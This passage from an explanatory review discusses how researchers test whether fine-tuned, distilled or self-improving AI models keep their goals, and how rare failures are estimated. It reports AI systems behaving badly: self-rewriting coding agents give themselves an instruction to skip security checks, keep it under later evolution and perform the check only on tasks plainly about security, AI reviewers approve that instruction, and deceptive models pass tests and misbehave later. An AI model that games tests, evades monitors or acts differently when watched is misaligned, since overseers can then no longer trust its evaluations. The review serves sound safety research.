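How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

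Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test. They compared copies of GPT-4o and 12 open models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Their benchmark had 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, that was trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would go after the other person with a gun. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

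GPT-4o showed the effect again, with misalignment rising by 13.4 percentage points on this benchmark and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Only two of the open models showed it in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three more models showed the effect in only one run. Both models that showed it twice had more than 200 billion weights, so small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

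*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a still lower estimate from Dickson, who found misalignment in well under 1% of responses from open models, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Dickson also found that the educational version of the insecure code raised misalignment significantly, which casts some doubt on Betley and co-authors' use of it as a control.

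The effect of fine-tuning depends on the data as well as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and co-authors in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data. A developer who tried only the code would have wrongly concluded that this model was not susceptible.

#### Stopping early

The misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, before its answers on the benchmark became significantly worse. Across the seven runs that produced the effect, stopping training before the misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from training for too long and can be avoided.

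Stopping training early is useful to developers, but finding the right point depends on testing a behaviour they might not have thought to test. Schreiber and Goldstein found each safe stopping point by scoring the saved versions on their misalignment benchmark. The benchmark also missed bad behaviour in the version of Qwen3-235B that had stopped early, which behaved much like the fully trained one when given prompts designed to provoke such behaviour. On the same prompts, the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code.

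Inoculation prompting, a different remedy, alters the training data to suppress the unwanted behaviour. It cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but certain prompts could bring much of it back.

#### A persona or a goal

That sensitivity to context is one reason to think that fine-tuning made an existing persona more likely to appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* takes this view. Afonin and co-authors, whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, put bad medical or security advice in the prompt and got misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time without any fine-tuning. Those answers can hardly have come from a goal learned in fine-tuning, so at least some of this behaviour was possible before it.

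Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that some questions bring out much worse answers than others after fine-tuning, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which ones. This is also consistent with training drawing on something the model already had.

None of these results rules out a changed goal, because the benchmarks score what a model writes about itself and other people. A model playing a villain and a model that wanted power could both write that they want to take over the world. To tell them apart, an examiner would have to give the model a task in which it could gain power, block the obvious way to gain it, and see whether the model looked for another.

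### Subliminal learning

With insecure code, a careful reader of the training data could at least see that something was wrong with it. Cloud and co-authors showed in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data in which nobody can see it. They called this subliminal learning. The experiments use distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical version:

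1. The researchers give a model a preference, for example by telling it that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any visible reference to cats.
3. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these examples.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student model often inherits the teacher model's preference. It can also inherit misalignment, as Schreiber and Goldstein note in their description of Cloud and co-authors' work. Because the data pass the filter, a developer who inspected them before training the successor would have no reason to reject them.

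#### Why the starting weights matter

In Cloud and co-authors' experiments, the effect generally did not occur when teacher and student came from models with different starting weights. A toy example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model has one trainable weight, w, which starts at 1. Its score for some number is 2w, and its liking for owls is 3w. Training the teacher to like owls more raises w to 1.5. This increases its liking for owls from 3 to 4.5 and, as a side effect, its number score from 2 to 3.

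A student that starts out identical learns to match the number score. To do this, it also has to raise w to 1.5, which raises its liking for owls to 4.5, although its training data never mentions owls. But if another student starts with different fixed connections, so that its liking for owls is −3w, matching the same number score lowers its liking from −3 to −4.5.

Real models have billions of weights, but a similar argument applies to the first small step of training. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights it shares with the student, and let J record how much each output on the training data responds to each weight. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's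 own change is

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore begins by moving towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training data are about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular preference comes across. It also says nothing about a student with different starting weights, because δ would no longer lead from the student to the teacher.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that shared starting weights are required. That now looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models with 160 million weights each. They compared each student's liking for an animal with that of controls, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

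| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is the percentage-point rise in the probability that the student names the animal. Students clearly pick up more of the teacher's preference when they share its starting weights, but they pick up some without sharing them. The effect was large in a few pairs, and one student gained 61 points from a teacher that shared neither its starting weights nor its data order. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

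Sharing a starting point with the teacher no longer gave students an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some with billions of weights, although the text again contained no animals. When Tang and colleagues also removed animal names from the probabilities, much less of the preference passed to the student, but some still did when teacher and student were the same model.

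They also found that testing a teacher didn't fully predict what it would pass on to its students. They taught teachers to favour bears by training them on documents that stated the preference. When they moved these statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher still favoured bears about as much, but its students acquired much less of the preference. So two versions of a model can score the same on a test and still produce different successors.

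#### A preference or a concept

A student model that names cats more often may have learned to prefer cats, or the concept of cats may just be more prominent in it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier results fit both explanations, because the teacher models always favoured the animal in question. A teacher that disliked owls would help distinguish the two, since its students might mention owls more often if they picked up only the concept, but should choose owls less often if they inherited the dislike.

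There is some evidence against the crudest version of this worry. Tang and colleagues found a much smaller increase on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal's name would be out of place, than on questions about preferences. But Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical to it. None of this shows that a student would make any effort to increase the number of owls in the world, as we would expect if that were its goal.

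### Drift over many revisions

Fine-tuning usually involves one change, so developers can compare the changed model with the original. A self-improving AI would make a long series of changes, each of which could look harmless next to the one before. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this situation. They had Qwen3-8B attempt 189 programming, maths and truthfulness tasks. After each attempt, the model received a new prompt with feedback on its answer and tried again, for up to 20 rounds.

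The monitor computes a Goal Drift Index, which is a weighted average of four differences between the current answers and the first ones:

0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

The process stops if the index goes above 0.44. To compare meaning, the monitor converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space. The difference in meaning between two answers is (1 − cos θ) / 2, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

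Sahoo and colleagues always compare each revised version with the first. If each revision turned the answer's embedding by 10 degrees in the same direction, a monitor that compared each version with the previous one would measure a difference of 0.008 every time and never raise an alarm. The difference from the first version would be 0.03 after two revisions, 0.25 after six and 0.5 after nine.

Measuring each version against the first separates steady movement from fluctuation. Adding up the small differences between successive versions does not. If the revisions repeatedly turned the answer 10 degrees one way and then 10 degrees back, the total would keep growing even though the answer kept returning to where it started.

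The index stayed below its threshold on average in all three task types, at 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for maths and 0.35 for truthfulness. The quality of the answers rose by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8% respectively. The monitor also checked explicit rules. The model broke none of them in programming or maths, but it broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks despite the low average drift, and 91 of these violations were fabrications.

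Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the monitoring, so how much it helped is hard to say. They also give conflicting figures for how many tasks settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%.

The bigger limitation is that the index, despite its name, measures differences between outputs. It would count a courier's switch to a faster route as drift, and it might barely register a one-word change that reverses an output's meaning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first version is already misaligned, the monitor measures distance from the wrong starting point.

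### A flaw that successors inherited

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied three AI coding agents that rewrite themselves. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tries each change on a set of test tasks instead of proving that it is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. All three agents run on a language model with fixed weights and improve themselves by editing their own instructions or tools.

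Roesner and Kohno gave the agents practice tasks that they could pass only by skipping a routine security check. In the successful runs, the agents wrote themselves a standing instruction to skip the check, or a tool that skipped it, and their scores on the practice tasks went up. The researchers then set ten ordinary tasks that didn't require skipping the check, and ran each three times. Agents from the successful runs wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions, while agents that had evolved on clean tasks did so in none.

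The next step was to take one contaminated agent from each system and let it go on evolving with different tasks:

| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 28 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

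The flaw survived the clean tasks because selection by test score removes only flaws that lower the score. Code that skips the check still works on those tasks, so an agent with the bad instruction scored as well as one without it. Even on tasks designed to remove the instruction, only one system, Hyperagents, deleted it completely. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept it in a conditional form.

Review by other AI models didn't reliably help either. In one system, three AI reviewers must consider every change. In some runs, all three endorsed the insecure instruction as a way to improve the score. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer whose only job was security, it approved the instruction in the first generation on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. It objected in the second generation, and the resulting code was safe.

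In a related experiment with a different security check, the contaminated agents skipped the check in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 ordinary solutions, depending on the system. But they always performed it on tasks whose names plainly concerned security, so an examiner who wrote obvious security tests would have passed every agent.

These attacks did not always work. Roesner and Kohno had to change one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompts, which had discouraged improvements specific to the test tasks. With some language models, the attacks failed in one system and worked in another. The results come from a few runs of each system, so they show that successors can inherit a flaw this way but not how often they would.

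This is the clearest case of a changed instruction. The model's weights stayed the same, so whatever dispositions they encode did too, and anyone could read the text that caused the insecure code. After further evolution deleted that text from Hyperagents, the insecure code disappeared, as we would expect if the instruction was responsible, though other parts of the agent may have changed at the same time. An examiner can't do the same with a fine-tuned model, because its new disposition isn't written in a sentence they can find and delete.

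### How to compare successive versions

The inherited flaw also shows why the choice of baseline matters. During the later evolution on clean tasks, each version wrote much the same insecure code as the one before it, so comparing consecutive versions would have shown almost no change. Comparing later versions with the first, uncontaminated agent would have exposed the flaw, provided the comparison included a task where the security check mattered.

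Comparing a changed system with its first version still doesn't show what caused the change. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations for systems that revise their own method of improvement. Suppose an AI courier rewrites the procedure it uses to upgrade itself. The examiner makes two copies with the same computing power, and lets one continue with the old procedure and the other with the new one. If one does better on the same outside tests, the examiner has some reason to attribute the difference to the procedure rather than to a head start or extra computing power.

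Roesner and Kohno's experiment has a similar structure, because they evolved the same starting agents on clean and contaminated tasks. *SAHOO* has no such comparison.

Pu and colleagues distinguish between testing a single update, testing what successors inherit and testing a revised method of improvement. A system can pass a test of each update while a problem builds up over many of them. They found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus on gains in capability, and less often check whether the same versions keep to their constraints and remain open to correction. To tell whether a changed model has the same goals, an examiner would need to run those checks on the model before and after the change, including in situations that neither version had practised.

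The tests must also stay the same throughout. Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can revise the criteria it uses to judge its own progress, a higher score may reflect only a change in those criteria.

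## Statistics of rare events and the weighting of agreement by stakes

Giving every version the same tests makes the results comparable, but the tests can miss the decisions that matter most if those decisions are rare. A random test large enough to catch them would usually be far larger than anyone could run, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from smaller tests.

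### Counting decisions and counting what is at stake

Let p(x) be how often input x occurs in use, and let s(x) be its stake, meaning how much could be lost if the system decides badly. The bracket [f(x) = g(x)] counts 1 when the two versions make the same decision and 0 when they don't. Then

frequency-weighted agreement = Σₓ p(x) · [f(x) = g(x)], and

stake-weighted agreement = Σₓ p(x) · s(x) · [f(x) = g(x)] / Σₓ p(x) · s(x).

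The two are equal if every decision has the same stake. Suppose instead that a courier service makes a million decisions, ten of which could bankrupt it:

| Kind of decision | Number | Stake of each | Total stake | Do the versions agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 999,990 | 1 | 999,990 | Always |
| Critical | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Never |

Frequency-weighted agreement is 999,990 / 1,000,000, or 99.999%. Stake-weighted agreement is 999,990 / 10,999,990, or about 9.1%.

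A tester who draws 10,000 decisions at random will probably see no difference. Each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being critical, so the chance that none is critical is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Weighting the results by stake afterwards doesn't help. If the sample contains no critical decision, the tester calculates a stake-weighted agreement of 100%. If it contains one, the tester gets 9,999 / 1,009,999, or about 1%. The true figure is 9.1%, and a sample of this size will never produce anything close to it.

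The tester would do much better by drawing decisions in proportion to their stakes. About 91% of the draws would then be critical, and with two draws the tester would miss the difference less than 1% of the time. But this only works if the tester knows beforehand which decisions are critical.

### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures still puts a limit on how common failures can be. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

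(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the **rule of three**: if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system a billion times, up to about 300,000 failures would still be consistent with those tests. The developers would need about three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses.

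The same rule applies if we count disagreements between two versions as failures. Three disagreements in 10,000 is 300 in a million, which is 30 times the number of critical decisions in the courier example. The test therefore can't rule out that the versions disagree on every critical decision.

The rule also assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the inputs the system will receive in use. If the tests leave out some kind of input, running more of them tightens the bound for the inputs they cover but gives no bound for the kind they omit.

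### Deciding what is at stake

Stake-weighted agreement depends heavily on the stakes people assign. Even if neither version's behavior changes, lowering the stake of each of the ten critical decisions from 1,000,000 to 100,000 raises agreement from 9.1% to 50%, and lowering it to 1,000 raises agreement to 99.0%.

The input often doesn't show how much is at stake. Two parcels can have identical labels when one contains a birthday card and the other insulin. The sender knows what is inside, the developer knows how the model was trained, and the person who needs the insulin may have no contact with either. Any of them could reasonably claim a say in how much the delivery matters.

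People who know all the facts may still disagree about which behaviours are catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. It counts destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. A transport regulator might classify the collision as catastrophic too.

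The original model could assign the stakes, but the examiner would then be relying on the values under examination. If the original rated forging delivery signals as harmless, those decisions would carry little weight, and a successor that forged more signals would still score well.

Another option is to build a separate system that recognises disasters. The Alignment Research Center calls this a catastrophe detector, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a good one. The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching any given catastrophe, and an AI must be able to do useful work while almost never setting it off. The center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI inspect what a stronger one proposes. The weaker AI could take more time, question the stronger one, run its own experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand. This could still fail if the stronger AI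 found a harmful action that the weaker one could not recognise, or if harmless actions set off too many false alarms.

Developers can improve on random testing without knowing the exact stakes of each decision. They can list decisions that are obviously critical, such as deleting backups or turning off monitoring, and test those heavily. But the list will omit situations they didn't think of, and in the experiments on goal misgeneralization, those were often the ones that mattered.

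### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

A test can provide evidence about failures even if none occurs, because some inputs come closer to causing one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, which is how likely it was to produce a particular behaviour. They used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

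Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

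Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.5 to the score:

| How rare the query is | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

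In this made-up test, the worst query produced the behaviour about 1% of the time, so a tester who sampled one answer per query would probably have missed it. A deployment 100 times larger is forecast to include a query that produces it about 20% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries asking Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

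They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The questions came with up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 on questions where that probability never exceeded one half under any instructions in the test. These cases matter more, because an ordinary test would have found nothing.

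A developer could make such forecasts for a model before and after a change. The two versions might give the same answer to every test query and still have lines with different slopes, which would be early evidence that they will differ on the rarest and most extreme inputs.

Even if no single query is very dangerous, the risks add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

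#### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. They point out that real adversaries may adapt to the model, and that users may find new uses for it. The largest deployment they simulated for the misuse forecasts was 500,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that a popular model handles.

The forecasts can fail even if the two distributions are identical. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied a kind of input common enough to turn up in deployment but too rare to turn up in the test. They told a model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts designed to extract the password. About 0.32% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break this particular model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment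 of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts then gave a forecast that was too low.

They constructed that example to make the method fail, but the method also failed on real prompts. They took user-written prompts labeled as toxic in a dataset and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. For one set of prompts, the actual value was more than 60 times the forecast.

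A better forecasting method may not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare behaviour. They also prove that however small the difference between the test and real-use distributions on a standard measure, the worst cases they produce can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

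One proposal is to train the model to be easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60 and the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When a safeguard was left out, however, training improved the forecasts partly by making the model worse, and the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

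This remedy is awkward for anyone trying to preserve a model's goals, because it is another round of fine-tuning that somebody has to check. Schwarzer and Niekum have a version that changes the model much less and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts. Both versions need examples of the rare kind of input in the training data, so they offer little protection against kinds that nobody has thought of.

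### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling doesn't extrapolate. The tester deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause a failure, then corrects for having drawn them too often. If p(x) is how often an input occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, then

failure rate ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)) · h(xᵢ),

where k is the number of tests and h(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise.

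Suppose a courier gets a chance to forge signals on one day in 100,000. A tester simulates 1,000 days and gives the courier that chance on 500 of them. Such days are 50,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each forgery is counted as 1/50,000 of a forgery. If the courier forges on 20 days, the estimated rate is 20 / (1,000 × 50,000), or 4 in 10 million. A test that sampled days at random would need millions of them to measure this rate.

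In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with others on very small language models of one, two and four layers. They looked for output tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and ran more than four billion inputs to establish the true rates. Each method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to work. Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates.

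Importance sampling requires the tester to find inputs that cause the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, whether the failure is impossible or just well hidden. The method is therefore at least as hard as red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

#### Rare answers to the same question

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a failure can also be a rare answer to an ordinary input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random answers to the same request:

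| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the middle column but not in the last one. If one were the other's successor, a test with one answer per request could easily miss the difference.

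Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which made it more likely to comply. They drew answers from the copy and weighted each one by how likely the original was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force and generally produced matching estimates. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

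The results also depend on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing. An examiner who tests two versions of a model on one wording of each question therefore learns little about how they respond to other wordings.

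Their method requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that can recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't notice.

#### Reaching the tail in steps

Conditional sampling needs no access to the weights. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does, then

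P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They drew 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 that produced the most severe answers. They then altered these prompts to generate 900 new samples, keeping only alterations whose answers were at least as severe as the cut-off, and repeated the process.

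For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of answers in the first set had at least 878 tokens. That cutoff rose to 1,719 tokens in the second set and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth and final set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer.

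The method works for long answers because length comes in degrees, so each step can start from prompts whose answers nearly reached the next length. A model that behaves perfectly until it sees one particular opportunity may produce no partial failures to start from.

The estimates also depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues use a second model to help generate sequences of tokens, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave extremely long answers to 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.9% of prompts from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often people will encounter the behaviour.

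These methods are still needed when prompts are realistic. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses conversations like those in actual use, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses resolution when an event is rare enough.

### Estimating failures that nobody can trigger

Some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Importance sampling would fail here because it couldn't feasibly find an input that produces a particular code. But the probability of that code is easy to estimate, because the outputs are spread almost as if they were random.

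A dangerous model's misbehaviour could also depend on a puzzle that the testers can't solve, just as the difference between Jagielski and colleagues' two networks does. To estimate the risk, the testers would then have to reason from the model's internal structure.

Wu and Hilton tried a simple version of this. They recorded the activations in a model's final layer on many random inputs and split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. They then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would produce the rare token. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Their experiments also covered only single-token outputs on artificial inputs, a much simpler problem than estimating whether an AI will carry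 out a harmful plan.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that better methods of this kind could expose a deceptive model, one that is malign but pretends to be benign during training. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. A search might never find the input that causes the mistake, but the model would still have a higher probability of catastrophic behaviour than a benign one. The center argues that even a rough estimate of this probability could be enough to distinguish the two, because catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident.

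This depends on the testers choosing a wide enough range of inputs. The center acknowledges that a deceptive model might be waiting for one particular situation that it knows will occur but the testers don't foresee. An estimate based on the testers' inputs would then miss the risk, unless the testers somehow used the model's knowledge of what it expects to encounter.

### Why tests leave out high-stakes cases

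Tests often omit high-stakes decisions for reasons other than chance. A hospital can't connect a new AI to a real patient's ventilator to find out whether the AI would shut it off. It has to use a simulation, which may differ from a real decision in ways the model can detect. Schwarzer and Niekum note that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one, as the Claude model did when it attacked real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

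Unusually high stakes may reveal that a situation is a test. Suppose a courier would steal a parcel only if it was worth more than $1 million, because it would lose its position for stealing. Its depot has never handled anything worth more than $500. If the owner stages a test with a million-dollar parcel, the courier has good reason to suspect that the parcel isn't real. It delivers the cheap parcels because they aren't worth stealing, and the expensive one because it expects to be caught. Its perfect record is therefore no evidence of what it will do with a real million-dollar parcel when it believes nobody is watching.

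A model doesn't have to recognise tests to pass them and misbehave later. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model could misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to matter over a long deployment. If it misbehaved on one input in ten million, it would have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 10,000 inputs, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a billion uses.

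The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs, on which a misbehaving AI couldn't do catastrophic harm, from dangerous inputs, on which it could. Developers can train and test freely on safe inputs, but they need to know whether good behaviour there will carry over to dangerous ones, where they might not be able to recover from a first failure. More tests on safe inputs can't answer this statistically, because the sample contains no dangerous inputs. Developers need some other reason to think the model will behave the same way on both, such as an understanding of how it makes decisions.

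RiskAverseOOD, a 2026 test, examines whether preferences that a model learned at low stakes carry over to high ones. This matters for changed models because a successor trained on small gambles could match its predecessor on all of them and still respond very differently to a gamble that puts everything at risk. But unless the tester puts something valuable at risk, the high stakes exist only in the description, and a good result is evidence about how the model responds to large numbers in a scenario, which may not match how it would respond to real stakes.

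### When frequency-weighted agreement is enough

For many systems, none of this is necessary. Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts making mistakes, its developers can correct them before anything irreversible happens.

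Frequency-weighted agreement suits this situation well. If a compressed model recommends a slower road in one case out of 1,000, the courier service loses a few minutes, and the developers can fix the problem next month. They don't have to assign stakes, and a modest random test measures agreement reliably. With 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, the measured agreement will be within about one percentage point of the true figure 95% of the time, however many decisions the system later makes. Stake weights could make the result worse, since a few badly chosen weights would dominate it.

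Developers can also lower the stakes. A courier service could require a person to approve any parcel worth more than 500 dollars, keep backups that its AI can't delete, and limit how much the AI can spend in a day. A single bad decision would then do limited harm, so the average would again be a sensible measure. The safeguards would need their own tests, because the harm stays limited only if they work when the AI makes a serious mistake.

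Christiano's condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people. A self-improving AI could easily violate this condition, because one of its decisions is which successor to build. People can correct a bad choice if they can still inspect and retrain the successor. But if the successor controls its own training, that one decision may determine all later ones, even though a frequency-weighted test counts it as only one case.

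## Interpretability studies that look for goal representations

Interpretability research aims to find out how a model makes decisions by examining the calculations inside it. Developers may be able to use it when they can't safely put the model in a dangerous situation. It is also the most direct way to check whether a successor has kept the old version's goal representations, provided that researchers can find those representations and show what they do.

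### Reading activations and changing them

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates w·h + b and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. To build a probe for whether a courier's van is full, researchers record activations when the van is full and when it is empty, and a training procedure finds values of w and b that separate the two cases. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain that information.

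A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a courier's network has one activation, h₁, that counts the deliveries an option would produce, and another, h₂, that counts the "delivered" signals it would produce. The courier always picks the option with the highest h₂, so changing h₁ doesn't affect its choice, but changing h₂ can. An examiner who only used a probe could read deliveries perfectly from h₁ and might wrongly conclude that the courier cares about deliveries.

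Researchers can show that a representation affects the network's behavior only through an intervention, which means changing an activation to see what happens. They can set an activation to a value they choose, add a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations (steering), or replace activations with those the network produced on another input (patching).

Interventions can also mislead. A large edit may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and an edit may have no effect because the network stores the same information elsewhere. A probe may fail because it is the wrong kind, which is one reason it is hard to prove that the CoinRun agent has no representation of the coin.

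### Cheese-tracking channels in a maze agent

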